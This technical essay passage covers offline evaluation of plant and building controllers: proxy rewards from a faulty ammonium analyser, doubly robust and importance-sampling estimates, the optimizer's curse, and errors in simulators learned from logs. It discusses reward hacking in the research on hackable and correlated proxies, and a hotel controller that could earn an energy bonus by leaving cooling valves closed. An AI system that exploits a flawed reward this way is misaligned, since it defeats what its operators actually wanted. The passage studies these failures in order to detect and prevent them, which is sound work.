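*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of controllers, if one controller in the set scores higher than another on one reward and lower on the other. The tank's recorded and real rewards are hackable relative to A and B, but not relative to B and the logged controller, because B scores higher on both. The paper proves that, over the set of all controllers, including those that randomize, a proxy and the real reward are hackable unless they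 order controllers identically or one of them gives every controller the same value. Few plant rewards could meet that standard, so it is more useful to compare specific controllers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, an optimized one and a reference one, which in a plant would be the candidate and the logged controller.

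### A longer log

More data makes the mistake about A harder to notice. A log of 100 hours would typically put A's gain over the logged controller between −0.1 and 1.9, and even that interval is rough because the log would contain only about one recorded breach. An engineer would probably call this result inconclusive and leave the plant unchanged. With 1,000 hours the interval is about 0.6 to 1.2, and with 10,000 hours it is 0.8 to 1.0. The real change of −0.7 lies outside both.

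The same happens to A's own score. At 10,000 hours its interval has narrowed from −1.5 ± 0.35 to −1.5 ± 0.11, still centred on the recorded value. At 1,000 hours the strict interval from Hoeffding's inequality seemed too wide to be useful, but it contained the real value of −3.5. At 10,000 hours it has shrunk to ±0.75 and excludes the real value.

*Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Madhow, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) bounds the error of an estimate built from counts of what happened in the log. The error is the distance between the estimate and the candidate's value under the rewards in the dataset. The bound adds up one term for each pair of situation and action. Each term grows with how often the candidate would be in that situation and take that action, and its main part shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of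 matching records. As matching records accumulate, the bound for A shrinks towards zero and the estimate converges to about −1.5.

Some estimation error also remains even with unlimited records. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, separate statistical error, which vanishes as records accumulate, from the error of fitting a value function with a formula that can't represent it. Poor coverage can multiply this second error. But it too is an error in estimating the recorded reward's value. A better formula would reduce it, but no formula would restore the 40 missing breaches.

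### When the correction removes the right answer

A doubly robust estimate starts from a prediction, which could in principle come from someone who knows things about the plant that aren't in the log. Suppose a process engineer has taken hand samples on busy nights and knows that low air at high load breaches the limit half the time. Her model predicts −6 for that combination, −1 for low air at low load, and −3 for high air. Averaging these predictions over A's actions gives A a value of −3.5, which is correct.

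The correction then compares her predictions with the log. In the 90 hours of low air at high load without a recorded breach, the recorded reward is −1, which is 5 better than she predicted. In the ten hours with a recorded breach it is −11, or 5 worse. Each of these hours has a weight of 5, so the correction is

```
[90 × 5 × (+5) + 10 × 5 × (−5)] / 1,000 = +2.0
```

and the doubly robust estimate is −3.5 + 2.0 = −1.5. The formula has replaced a correct answer with the proxy value.

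Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) stress in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that with known probabilities, a bad prediction only widens the interval and doesn't bias the estimate. This property makes the method attractive, but by the same argument, a prediction that contains true information about unrecorded breaches can't change the estimate on average either.

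A team that chose between prediction models in the usual way, by accuracy and narrow intervals, would also reject hers, the only one that accounts for the breaches. In held-out hours of low air at high load, her model's mean squared error against the recorded reward is 25, while a model that predicts the recorded average of −2 has an error of 9. The interval on A's doubly robust estimate is also wider with her model, at ±0.46 compared with ±0.30 for the other.

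Her prediction would have survived in a worse log, the one with no low air at high load, where the correction is zero.

### Two differences in one claimed gain

A claimed improvement compares two controllers, so estimation error and reward error both enter as differences:

```
claimed gain − real gain = (E_cand − E_log) + (R_cand − R_log)
```

Here E is the estimation error (estimate minus proxy value), R is the reward error (proxy value minus real value), and the subscripts denote the candidate and the logged controller. In the 1,000-hour log, the estimation errors happen to be zero. A's reward error is 2.0 and the logged controller's is 0.4, so the estimate of A's gain is 1.6 too high (0.9 instead of −0.7).

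Errors from the reward and from estimation can partly offset each other. This happens in the log where chance produced 120 hours of low air at high load, with 12 recorded breaches. Ordinary importance sampling gives an estimate of −1.7 for A, and the logged controller averages −2.38, so the claimed gain is 0.68. This overstates the real gain by 1.38, because the reward adds 1.6 and estimation subtracts 0.22. Reducing the estimation error in this log would move the claimed gain toward 0.9, which is further from the real gain.

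The reward part can be broken down further. Skalse and colleagues build their results on the fact that a controller's value is linear in its visits. It equals the reward for each state and action, multiplied by how often the controller visits that pair, summed over all pairs. The difference in reward error is therefore

```
R_cand − R_log = Σ [ d_cand(s,a) − d_log(s,a) ] · e(s,a)
```

where d(s,a) is the share of hours a controller spends in state s taking action a, and e(s,a) is the recorded reward minus the real one, on average. In the tank, e is 4 for low air at high load and zero everywhere else. The logged controller spends 10% of its hours there and A spends 50%, so the difference is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. B spends none, which gives −0.1 × 4 = −0.4.

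The formula shows why a constant error in the hourly cost doesn't affect a comparison between two controllers that run for the same length of time. Suppose the blower's electricity meter also measures the consumption of the lights in the site office, which adds 0.5 to the cost of every hour. The shares of hours add up to 1 for each controller, so the 0.5 appears once on each side and cancels. The error doesn't cancel when the run times differ. If a reactor start-up takes ten hours under the logged controller and eight under the candidate, the lights add 5.0 to the first total and 4.0 to the second, so the meter overstates the candidate's saving by 1.0 per start-up.

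An error that depends only on the state cancels out of a comparison between controllers if they can't influence that state. For example, an analyser that misreads in cold water affects all controllers alike, because blower settings don't change the season. If it misreads at high ammonium, the error doesn't cancel, because the air supply helps determine how often ammonium is high.

Reward error that depends on the action directly distorts the comparison between controllers, because they choose different actions. In the tank, the analyser misses four in five breaches whatever the blower is doing. The reward error still depends on the action, because only low air causes breaches for the analyser to miss.

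The miss rate can also vary with the action. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, re-examined data on a care programme for high-risk patients, in which the cost of a patient's care served as a proxy for medical need. Among patients in need, cost missed 39% of those outside the programme and 13% of those enrolled. Among patients not in need, it wrongly flagged 37% of those outside and 64% of those enrolled. The paper suggests that closer supervision of enrolled patients raises their costs. A plant could have the same problem if its operators took extra hand samples whenever they ran low air. More low-air breaches would then reach the log, and low air would look worse than a high-air setting that breached the limit just as often. The paper's method can correct for such errors if the error rates for each action are known, or if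 assumptions can be made that determine them.

### How far the reward part can go

Engineers who don't know the reward error may still be able to bound it. The simplest bound assumes that the recorded reward is never wrong by more than ε, in any state and for any action. Each controller's hourly value is then off by at most ε, and the gain by at most 2ε. (For a total over T hours, the bound on the gain's error is 2εT.) In the tank, ε is 4, so if A's claimed gain is 0.9, its real gain could be anywhere from −7.1 to 8.9. This range is valid but too wide to help engineers decide whether to install A.

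Knowing more about the error tightens the limit, as the table shows.

| What the engineers know | Most the log can overstate A's gain | Most it can overstate B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The error is at most 4 in either direction | 8 | 8 |
| Also how often each controller visits each combination | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Also that the recorded reward is never too low | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Also that the error occurs only with low air at high load | 1.6 | 0 |

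Errors cancel wherever the two controllers spend the same share of their hours, and the second row uses this. The third row assumes that the analyser may miss breaches but never records a breach that didn't happen. With everything in the last row, the engineers can approve B, because its claimed gain of 0.4 exceeds its limit of zero. They still can't approve A, because its claimed gain of 0.9 is below its limit of 1.6. To decide this, they need to know how the analyser can fail and how much a failure can change the reward, but not how many breaches it missed.

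A limit based on ε alone is most useful for errors that are small everywhere, such as rounding or the tolerance of a meter. Even with the visit shares from the second row, ε would have to be below about 0.7 to confirm A's claimed gain and below about 0.6 to confirm B's. The limit is usually too loose for errors that are large but confined to a few situations, because ε must cover the worst situation and then applies to all the others. Sometimes no useful ε exists. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find that in many realistic cases the proxy can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states. An ammonium analyser that cannot read above 20 mg/l is a plausible example, since it gives the same reading for a concentration slightly above that level and for a serious spill.

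Laidlaw and colleagues replace ε with the correlation r between the proxy and the real reward, measured over the situations and actions that occur under a "base policy". For a plant, the natural base policy is the logged controller. They call it reward hacking when a controller optimized for a positively correlated proxy earns less real reward than the base policy, and they prove a lower limit on the real gain:

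```
real gain / σ_real  ≥  (1/r) · [ recorded gain / σ_rec − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]
```

The two σ terms are the standard deviations of the real and recorded rewards under the logged controller. The χ² term measures how differently the two controllers spend their time. In the tank, it is the average squared importance weight minus 1, which is 2.5 for A and 0.625 for B. It also determines the effective sample size, which for A is 286 of the 1,000 hours.

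The correlation in the tank is 0.49, so the formula gives a lower limit of −0.91 for A's real gain and −0.61 for B's. A's actual gain of −0.7 is close to its limit, while B's gain of +0.8 is far above its limit. Because both limits are negative, they don't show that either candidate is an improvement, but a team that ranked candidates by these limits would correctly put B ahead of A. With the same recorded gains, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 for A's limit to be positive and 0.81 for B's.

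A high correlation isn't reassuring by itself. Suppose the logged controller used low air in only 1% of high-load hours. This flawed combination would make up 0.5% of the log, and the correlation would rise to 0.95, but A's real value would still be −3.5. The problem would show up in χ², which would rise to 50 because A spends half its time in that combination. If the logged controller never used low air at high load, the formula wouldn't apply. Even when it does apply, the log doesn't contain the real rewards needed to calculate r and σ_real.

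Laidlaw and colleagues argue that when actions affect later conditions in a plant, controllers should be compared by the states they visit as well as the actions they choose. Suppose a candidate has a 5% chance each hour of departing from the logged controller's choice, and each departure leaves the bacteria short of oxygen for the rest of the day. The candidate will depart at least once on 71% of days. The two controllers will therefore spend much of their time in different conditions, although their choices differ in only 5% of hours. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no measure based only on action probabilities can guarantee a real gain.

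### The best of twenty candidates

Teams usually evaluate more than one candidate. They might train 20 controllers with different settings, score each one from the log and take the one with the highest score. Suppose all 20 are equally good, the recorded reward is perfect, and each score has an independent standard error of 0.177, the figure for A at 1,000 hours. According to an approximation by Chen and Tyler (1999), the highest of 20 independent normal errors averages about 1.86 standard errors, so the winner's score will be too high by about 0.33 an hour on average. This average error rises to 0.44 with 100 candidates and 0.57 with 1,000.

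*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) makes the general point that decision-makers should expect to be disappointed by the option with the highest estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations for three equal options, but it falls to 0.54 when their true values are spaced one standard deviation apart. The second figure comes from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced the original paper's figure of 0.22 because of a simulation error.

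Candidates scored on the same log usually share some of their random error, which also reduces the effect. If every pair of the 20 scores has a correlation of 0.5, the winner's excess falls from 0.33 to 0.23.

The standard remedy is to score the selected controller again on records that weren't used to train or select it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the optimizer can use the situations in the test data, as long as it doesn't use the outcomes.

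Partial versions of the remedy can fail. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, used simulated logs to study rules that offer a treatment to the highest-scoring share of a population. When Li split the data for the prediction model but still fitted the rule to all of it, the doubly robust estimate was more optimistic than with no split. Evaluating each rule only on data not used to fit it reduced the bias by 58% to 92% in eight settings with known effects, seven of which used the same background data. The resulting figure is the value of the procedure that produces the rules, which may differ from the value of the single rule fitted to the full data. This difference matters for a plant because it installs only one controller.

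Scoring the selected controller on fresh records doesn't remove the reward error that helped it get selected. Suppose the 20 candidates have equal real values, but their reward errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.177, the same as the estimation noise. The winner then looks 0.47 better than it is. Scoring it again on a fresh log removes half of that, 0.23, because the new records have different noise. The other 0.23 remains because the new records come from the same analyser. Using a much longer log for the original selection would reduce the noise, but the choice would then depend almost entirely on reward error, and the winner would still look 0.33 too good.

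### The same reward in training, selection and evaluation

Training a controller on the tank's log would produce A even if nobody proposed it, because training would select the blower setting with the better average recorded reward at each load. That setting is low air at both low load (−1 against −3) and high load (−2 against −3). With the real rewards, the high-load comparison would be −6 against −3, and training would produce B. If the team compared A with B on the recorded reward, it would choose A, and evaluating A on a fresh log would return about −1.5 and confirm the choice.

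The search would reject A only if the analyser recorded more than 40% of breaches. Even then, someone who proposed A for other reasons could get it approved. At 60%, A's recorded value is −2.5 and the logged controller's is −2.6, so A appears to gain 0.1 when it really loses 0.7. This false gain disappears only when the analyser records at least 65% of breaches.

Bastani and colleagues describe a similar loss of independence when a team uses a prediction model both to choose decisions and to evaluate them. They reviewed 55 papers published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize decisions and reported an improvement. All but two calculated the improvement with a model, and 35 used the same model that had produced the decisions. In one of their examples, a setting can range from 0 to 1. The outcome rises steadily until the setting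 reaches, say, 0.9, then falls to zero at 1. A straight line through the origin fits well over nearly all of the range. The optimizer chooses 1, where the line predicts 95% of the best possible outcome but the true outcome is zero.

Splitting the data doesn't help in that example, because two lines fitted to separate halves have the same error. Bastani and colleagues also simulated the placement of refugees in cities, with employment rates set so that no placement rule could beat random assignment. Model-based evaluation still estimated gains of around 60%. They recommend evaluating with importance weights on held-out data, with or without a model's predictions as a baseline, because the recorded outcomes can then reveal the model's errors.

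That advice works when the recorded outcomes are correct. In the tank, following it gives A a score of −1.5. With enough data, fitted Q evaluation and a simulator learned from the log would give the same score. Their agreement would be good evidence that the estimation error is small, but not that A avoids breaches, because all the methods would rely on the same analyser's breach data. An independent check would need a measurement used in neither the search nor the estimate, such as hand samples taken during hours of low air at high load.

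## A heated building: simulating the controller in a model learned from logs

Many buildings run their heating by fixed rules, such as switching it on below one temperature and off above another. In *Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning*, an early study of off-policy evaluation for buildings, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020) looked for a method that would work on the logs these rules produce.

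They ruled out importance sampling and doubly robust estimates because both require a logged controller that sometimes takes the candidate's actions. Instead, they simulated the candidate controllers in a model of the building fitted to the log. A model can give a prediction for any action, but its predictions for actions missing from the log are extrapolations.

### The method and its test

The building was itself a simulation, so the estimates could be checked. Chen and colleagues used EnergyPlus, a program that simulates buildings' energy use, to represent a 600-square-metre space on Carnegie Mellon University's campus. Hot water flows through the heating system at a constant rate, and a controller sets the water's temperature every 15 minutes. The logged controller was proportional, meaning it raised the water temperature in proportion to how far the room was below its target, the *setpoint*.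 Chen and colleagues produced the log by running this controller through January to March of a typical weather year.

The cost of each step is

```
cost = w · (room temperature − setpoint)² + water temperature
```

The squared term stands for discomfort and the water temperature stands for energy. The weight w is 3 when people are in the space and 0.1 when it is empty. The evaluation then has four steps:

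1. Fit a linear autoregressive model to the log. It predicts the next room temperature as a weighted sum of the last 12 room temperatures (three hours), the water temperature, and outside influences such as the weather.
2. Start a simulated day at midnight. Calculate the candidate's water temperature, use the model to predict the next room temperature, feed that back to the candidate, and continue to the end of the day.
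3. Add up the costs and average them over many simulated days.
4. Build 100 new logs by drawing records at random from the original, refit the model to each, and repeat the evaluation to see how much the answer varies.

On weather from a different year, the model's typical error was 0.14 °C.

The ten candidates were snapshots of a neural network learning to imitate the logged controller. Chen and colleagues took one after every second pass through the data, from the 12th to the 30th. The imitation error fell during training, but it wasn't enough to tell which snapshot heated the building best. Energy cost was lowest at the 20th pass and discomfort at the 30th.

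The estimates differed from the results of running the candidates in EnergyPlus by an average of 1.84% for energy and 14.1% for comfort. The daily energy cost was roughly 1,100 and the comfort cost 200 to 300, so the comfort error was also larger in absolute terms. The model overestimated costs throughout, but this barely changed the ranking, and an engineer using it would have picked the right candidate. Some of the intervals missed the true value. For the candidate studied most closely, the 95% interval contained the true energy cost but not the true comfort cost.

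### How small errors build up

The study reports a test error of 0.14 °C but doesn't specify how far ahead the model was predicting. Accuracy over one step is weak evidence of accuracy over a simulated day, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next.

An invented room shows the effect. Let x be the room temperature, u the water temperature, and t the 15-minute step:

```
x(t+1) = 0.95·x(t) + 0.02·u(t) + 0.25
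```

Water at 40 °C keeps this room at 21 °C. Suppose the fitted model matches the room except that every prediction is 0.05 °C too warm. If the water follows a fixed schedule, 95% of each step's error carries over to the next, and the model adds another 0.05 °C. The simulated room is 0.19 °C too warm after an hour and 1.0 °C too warm after a day. Random prediction errors of the same typical size would partly cancel, and the typical error in the simulated temperature would level off at about 0.16 °C.

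A controller that responds to the room temperature hides part of this error. Suppose it sets the water to 40 °C, plus 5 °C for each degree the room is below 21 °C. The simulated room is too warm, so the controller lowers the water temperature, and the error in room temperature levels off at 0.33 °C. But the simulated water is then about 1.7 °C cooler than it would be in the real building, which makes the candidate look cheaper to run. Checking only the room temperatures would miss this part of the error.

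Squaring makes the comfort cost more sensitive to simulation errors than the energy cost. If the real room is 0.5 °C above its setpoint and the simulated one is 0.83 °C above, the squared deviation is 0.69 instead of 0.25. The 1.7 °C error in the water temperature changes the energy cost by only about 4%. This probably partly explains why Chen and colleagues got much larger percentage errors for comfort than for energy. Purely random errors are an unlikely explanation because their estimates of discomfort were too high, while a simulation that leaves out random disturbances gives a steadier room than the real one and so tends to underestimate discomfort.

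One defence is to keep the simulated runs short. In *Counter-Dyna*, Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues (2026) simulate a house for 24 hours at a time, starting from conditions that actually occurred. They also replay the recorded weather instead of predicting it, since heating a house doesn't change the weather.

Restarting the simulation every day can introduce a different error. Suppose a candidate for the invented room drops the water to 20 °C at 8 p.m., after everyone has left. By midnight the room has cooled from 21 °C to 16.5 °C. If each simulated day starts from a midnight in the log, the next day starts with a room that the logged controller kept warm, and the candidate's simulated cost omits the reheating. A search for the lowest simulated cost would quickly find candidates that benefit from this omission.

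### What the bootstrap leaves out

The resampling in step 4 is called the *bootstrap*. Each new log has as many records as the original, but some records appear several times and others not at all. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates form the interval. Its width measures how much the estimate depends on which records happened to be in the log.

Chen and colleagues point out that this leaves out two sources of bias. The real building may not follow the chosen type of formula, and the log covers only some of the possible conditions and actions. Resampling can't correct either bias, because every refitted model uses the same formula and draws on the same limited records.

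Suppose the logged water temperatures range from 30 to 45 °C, and within this range each extra degree warms the room by 0.02 °C per step. Above 45 °C the effect is only half as large. If a candidate controller uses water at 60 °C, the last 15 degrees warm the room by 0.15 °C per step, but a linear model predicts 0.30 °C. The predictions of the 100 refitted models might range from 0.29 to 0.31 °C. This range is narrow because the log determines the effect below 45 °C precisely, but the error comes from the smaller effect above 45 °C.

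The bootstrap can also estimate a bias and subtract it. If the original estimate is 1,100 and the refitted models average 1,102, the corrected estimate is 1,098. This removes bias from fitting a model to a limited sample. If the true cost is 1,080, the correction only reduces the error from 20 to 18. In the study, the correction barely changed the estimates, although they were clearly biased.

Drawing records one at a time can also make the interval too narrow, even for the uncertainty that it does measure. A cold week contributes 672 records that are not independent, because they share the same weather and much of the same model error. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026), a study of hotel cooling, draws blocks of seven consecutive days to calculate intervals for energy savings. This deals with the shared weather but not with a wrong formula or missing conditions. Fitting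 several models and penalising a candidate where they disagree also helps little if all the models are wrong in the same way.

### A model that fits the log and gets the heating wrong

A model can predict the log accurately without having learned what the heating does. Suppose the invented room's log comes entirely from the controller described above, with the water at 40 °C plus 5 °C for each degree the room is below 21. Sunshine and visitors move the room temperature up and down a little, but the water temperature always follows from the room temperature. Substituting the controller's rule into the room's equation gives

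```
x(t+1) = 0.85·x(t) + 3.15
```

This equation has no heating term, yet it fits the log exactly as well as the real equation. It is also just as accurate on held-out records and for any candidate controller that copies the logged one perfectly.

Suppose a candidate controller keeps the water at 30 °C. The equation without heating predicts that the room will stay at 21 °C and the cost will be 30 per step, compared with 40 for the logged controller. The real room cools to 17 °C, which raises the cost in occupied hours to 30 + 3 × 4² = 78. The evaluation therefore shows a saving of 10 per step, when the cost in those hours actually rises by 38. Changes in the setpoint would help engineers tell the two equations apart, because the same room temperature would then occur with different water temperatures.

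Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran into a milder form of this problem in an occupied house in Indiana. (Two of them, Chen and Bergés, also worked on the 2020 study.) The log for one of their controllers had mostly constant setpoints. Several of the models they fitted to it had a lower prediction error than the one they chose, but seemed to underestimate the heating badly. They noticed this when they simulated an hour at full heat and looked at the temperature rise. But the chosen model had errors too. As it updated itself in the house, its estimate of solar heating became negative, which would mean that sunshine cooled the rooms.

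The hotel study started with a model that made predictions from the seven most similar moments in the log. The hotel's existing controls open a cooling valve when a room is hot, so for some units the model linked an open valve with a hot room and failed to predict the cooling that followed. For 26 of 45 units, it also predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the raw data. Ali and colleagues corrected the energy predictions by preventing them from falling as the valve opened, but later abandoned the simulator.

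These examples suggest that engineers should test how a model responds to a change in the controls, as well as measure its prediction error. A review of data-centre cooling, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), observes that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy savings achieved.

### Candidates trained to beat the old controller

Chen and colleagues tested their model on a fairly easy task. All ten candidates imitated the logged controller, so they mostly stayed in conditions that the log covered. The model also overestimated every candidate's costs, and errors that are similar for all candidates cancel out in a ranking.

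Both advantages would probably disappear if engineers trained a candidate controller to lower the cost. Training favours actions whose cost the model underestimates, and evaluating the candidate in the same model repeats the error. The logged controller, meanwhile, gets a fairly accurate score. The study didn't include such a candidate.

Counter-Dyna gives an idea of how much accuracy a learned model might lose on unfamiliar actions. Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues trained their model for five weeks in a simulated house with a heat pump, then tested it on one-day runs. The root mean squared error was 0.08 °C for the actions in the training data and 0.90 °C for other actions. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the paper reports larger mean absolute errors (0.19 and 1.66 °C), and a mean absolute error cannot exceed the root mean squared error on the same data. On either measure, the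 error was around ten times as large for the unfamiliar actions.

They still consider the model good enough for training, and their controllers did perform well in the simulated house. That doesn't make the model good enough for evaluation, which requires it to predict accurately how much better one action is than another. Training can succeed without that accuracy if the model usually predicts which action is better.

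Improving the controller can also lead to conditions that are absent from the original data. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) describes this in a fluid circulated by heat. A model trained on random actions couldn't predict a flow pattern that appeared only as the controller improved, and the controller's training in that model stalled. A second model, trained on data from the improving controller, predicted the pattern but was less accurate for the initial flow. Collecting such data at a plant would mean running the untested controller.

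Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, studied which logs are suitable for training. They simulated a mixed-use building and a data centre. Ordinary learning algorithms did well on a log with plenty of experimentation, but much worse on one from a well-trained controller that varied its actions in only 10% of steps. Algorithms that penalise unfamiliar actions or keep the candidate's actions close to the logged ones handled both logs. Some imperfect data helped. In the data centre, when the variations were small, the best results came from a log whose controller varied 20% of its actions.

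Wang and colleagues used the simulator to test the controller from every stage of training and reported the best outcome, so those results don't show that anyone could have identified the best controller from the log. Plant operators would have to choose a stage using an offline estimate, and they could lose some or all of the benefit if the estimate were poor.

### What the cost formula counts

Chen and colleagues give a reason for each part of their formula. At a constant flow, the heat demand rises linearly with the water temperature. For small deviations from the setpoint, a standard index of the percentage of people who would be uncomfortable rises roughly with the square of the deviation. They also say engineers can replace the formula with one that reflects what matters to the people responsible for a building.

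The weights still involve a judgement. Being 1 °C off the setpoint with people present counts as much as being 5.5 °C off in an empty building. Because the error is squared, one occupied hour at 2 °C off counts as much as four at 1 °C off. The penalty is also the same whether a room is too warm or too cold.

Water temperature is an imperfect measure of energy use because a cold room draws more heat from the same water. If the heat transferred is proportional to the difference between water and room temperature, water at 40 °C gives about 21% more heat to a room at 17 °C than to one at 21 °C. The formula applies the same energy penalty in both cases. A candidate controller that lets the building cool overnight and reheats it in the morning would therefore appear to use less energy than it does.

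The study couldn't detect such errors, because it used the same formula for the estimates and for the true costs in EnergyPlus. The figures of 1.84% and 14.1% measure only estimation error.

The house in Indiana provides some evidence about people's actual comfort. Mulayim and colleagues tested two controllers there for about a month each. One used reinforcement learning, adjusting its model and its priorities as it ran, and the other planned ahead with a fixed model. The residents reported discomfort three times under the learning controller. Two of those times, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had asked for at that time, so the discomfort term in Chen and colleagues' formula would have been zero.

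The estimated energy savings also depended on whether savings from keeping the house cooler were counted. After adjusting for the weather, the learning controller used 20.9% less energy than a constant setpoint and the planning controller used 18.1% less, but both had kept the house cooler. When the researchers gave no credit for lower indoor temperatures, the savings fell to 8.0% for the learning controller and 11.3% for the planning controller. The difference between the two controllers wasn't statistically significant either way, and the trials took place in different winters. Still, an offline evaluation would have to decide whether to credit cooler rooms before it could rank the candidates.

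In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) used another simulated house to compare controllers that weigh discomfort against energy use with controllers that treat the comfort range as a strict limit. At the largest weight they tried, switching between the two approaches changed energy use by 7 to 33%, while switching among three algorithms changed it by at most 2%. They also cite a review of 79 studies, which found 68 reward formulas whose weights researchers had chosen by trial and error.

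### How far the evidence reached in a hotel

Ali and colleagues had a more direct problem with their reward, which gave a bonus for using less energy than a target. A controller could earn the bonus by leaving the cooling valve closed while the rooms became uncomfortable, so they set the bonus to zero. In their simulator, a controller trained with the revised reward reduced comfort violations on one unit from 57.4% to 42.3% and used 90.2% as much energy as before. They treat this as a result about the simulator, not the hotel.

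They distinguish five levels of evidence: comparisons in a simulator, measurements on held-back records, shadow mode, an active pilot, and an independent check of the savings. In shadow mode, the controller calculates valve positions from live readings but doesn't move the valves. This can expose software faults and implausible commands, but it can't show how the rooms would respond, because the existing controls still set the valves.

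Ali and colleagues tested the version without a simulator on held-back records. Their measurements included how far its valve positions were from the existing controller's, and how often its larger departures from that controller went in the physically sensible direction, such as more cooling for a hot room. They also replayed 60 days of records. They conclude that this kind of evidence can show that a controller is fit for a pilot, but not that it performs better than the existing one.

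They estimate that, at only 68% confidence, a pilot would need about four weeks to measure a 10% saving to within half its size, and about four months for a 5% saving. For comparison, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report savings of about 9% and 13% from live trials at two sites. The hotel's pilot has not started. An earlier version of the controller has been running in shadow mode on 104 cooling units since September 2026, but the energy meter needs repair, so nobody can yet calculate the energy part of its score.

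## The NeoRL benchmark: picking a controller by fitted Q evaluation

Chen and colleagues could pick the best of ten heating controllers from a log, but all ten imitated the logged controller. A team that trains controllers by several methods can end up with hundreds of candidates that behave very differently, and it can usually try only one or two on the plant. NeoRL, the set of test problems by Qin and colleagues, includes a test of how well a method chooses among such candidates. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE), a common method, did poorly.

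### Repeated regression on the log

FQE doesn't simulate the plant. It learns a function q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward if the plant takes action a in state s and the candidate makes every decision after that. Each row of the log must contain a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Engineers don't need to know how probable the logged controller's actions were. The method has five steps:

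1. Set q to zero everywhere.
2. For each row, calculate a target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted prediction for the candidate's action in the next state.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the targets from the states and actions. This is the new q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle.
5. Average the predictions for the candidate's actions over the starting states.

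```
target = r + γ · q(s′, π(s′))
```

Here s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the candidate's action there, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

In the invented tank, candidate A always runs the blower on low. The first targets are the rewards, so low air gets −1 at low load and −2 on average at high load. The next hour's load is equally likely to be low or high, so the average prediction for A's next action is −1.5. With γ = 0.9, the second round adds 0.9 × (−1.5) to each reward and gives −2.35 and −3.35. Each further round includes one more hour of discounted reward, and the average prediction settles at −15. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives −1.5 an hour.

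Step 2 requires a prediction for the candidate's action even if the log doesn't contain it. Suppose the logged controller always uses high air at high load. A simple regression might add one effect for the load and another for the blower. At low load, the reward is 2 higher with low air than with high air, and with high air the reward is the same at both loads. The regression therefore predicts −1 for low air at high load, when the correct figure is −2. In the next round, this error enters the target of every row that precedes a high-load hour, including rows that the log covers well. A's estimated value settles at −10 instead of −15, even though the regression fits its targets perfectly in every round.

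The feedback can also make the predictions grow without limit. Suppose a blower has always run at speed 50, at a cost of 1 an hour, and the true cost is proportional to speed. The candidate would run it at 60, so its true value with γ = 0.9 is −12. If the regression is a straight line through the origin, it correctly makes the hourly cost proportional to speed, but it also makes all later costs proportional to the current speed. Its prediction for speed 60 is always 1.2 times its prediction for speed 50, so each round multiplies the predicted future cost by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 before adding another hour's cost. The candidate's estimated value is −17 after ten rounds and about −690 after 50. For a candidate that runs the blower at 40, the predictions settle at −2.9, but the true value is −8.

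Qin and colleagues found that FQE's predictions tended to explode in this way, and they prevented it by limiting the targets. They took the range of rewards in the validation data, extended it by 20% of its width at each end, and divided the endpoints by 1 − γ. For the tank, where hourly rewards run from −11 to −1, this would allow values between −130 and +10, so a controller could still get a positive score even though every reward is negative.

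### Narrow logs and an industrial task

Most earlier benchmarks for learning from logs used data with a lot of experimentation. Qin and colleagues argue in the 2022 conference version that real logs are narrower and often small. Their example is a power network with a decision every five minutes, whose log yields only about 52 runs a year if each run lasts a week.

To imitate such logs, they trained a controller in each simulated environment and saved versions that reached about 25%, 50% and 75% of the best performance. These versions produced the low-, medium- and high-quality logs, usually with random noise added to a fifth of the actions. The training logs contain about 100, 1,000 or 10,000 runs. At each quality level, three similar controllers produced the training log and a fourth produced a separate test log one-tenth the size.

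The environments include walking and running robots, share trading and energy storage in buildings. The *industrial benchmark* is the closest to a process plant. Hein and colleagues designed it in 2017 to reproduce typical difficulties of controlling gas turbines, wind turbines and chemical reactors. At each step, the controller proposes changes to three settings and receives six readings, including energy consumption and fatigue (wear on the equipment). The readings are noisy, and some effects of an action appear only later.

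Delayed effects are a problem for FQE if the state doesn't contain enough history. Suppose low air at 10:00 raises ammonium at the outlet at 16:00, and the state contains only current outlet readings. The 10:15 row looks the same whether the air was low or high at 10:00, so the regression can't link the later penalty to the action that caused it. The industrial task avoids much of this by including the last 30 steps of readings in the state. Each state has 182 numbers, including two that record the reward.

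Qin and colleagues added no noise to the actions in the industrial logs, because the process was already highly random. The separate test log comes from a single deterministic controller, so it covers only one action in any given state.

### Choosing among hundreds of walking controllers

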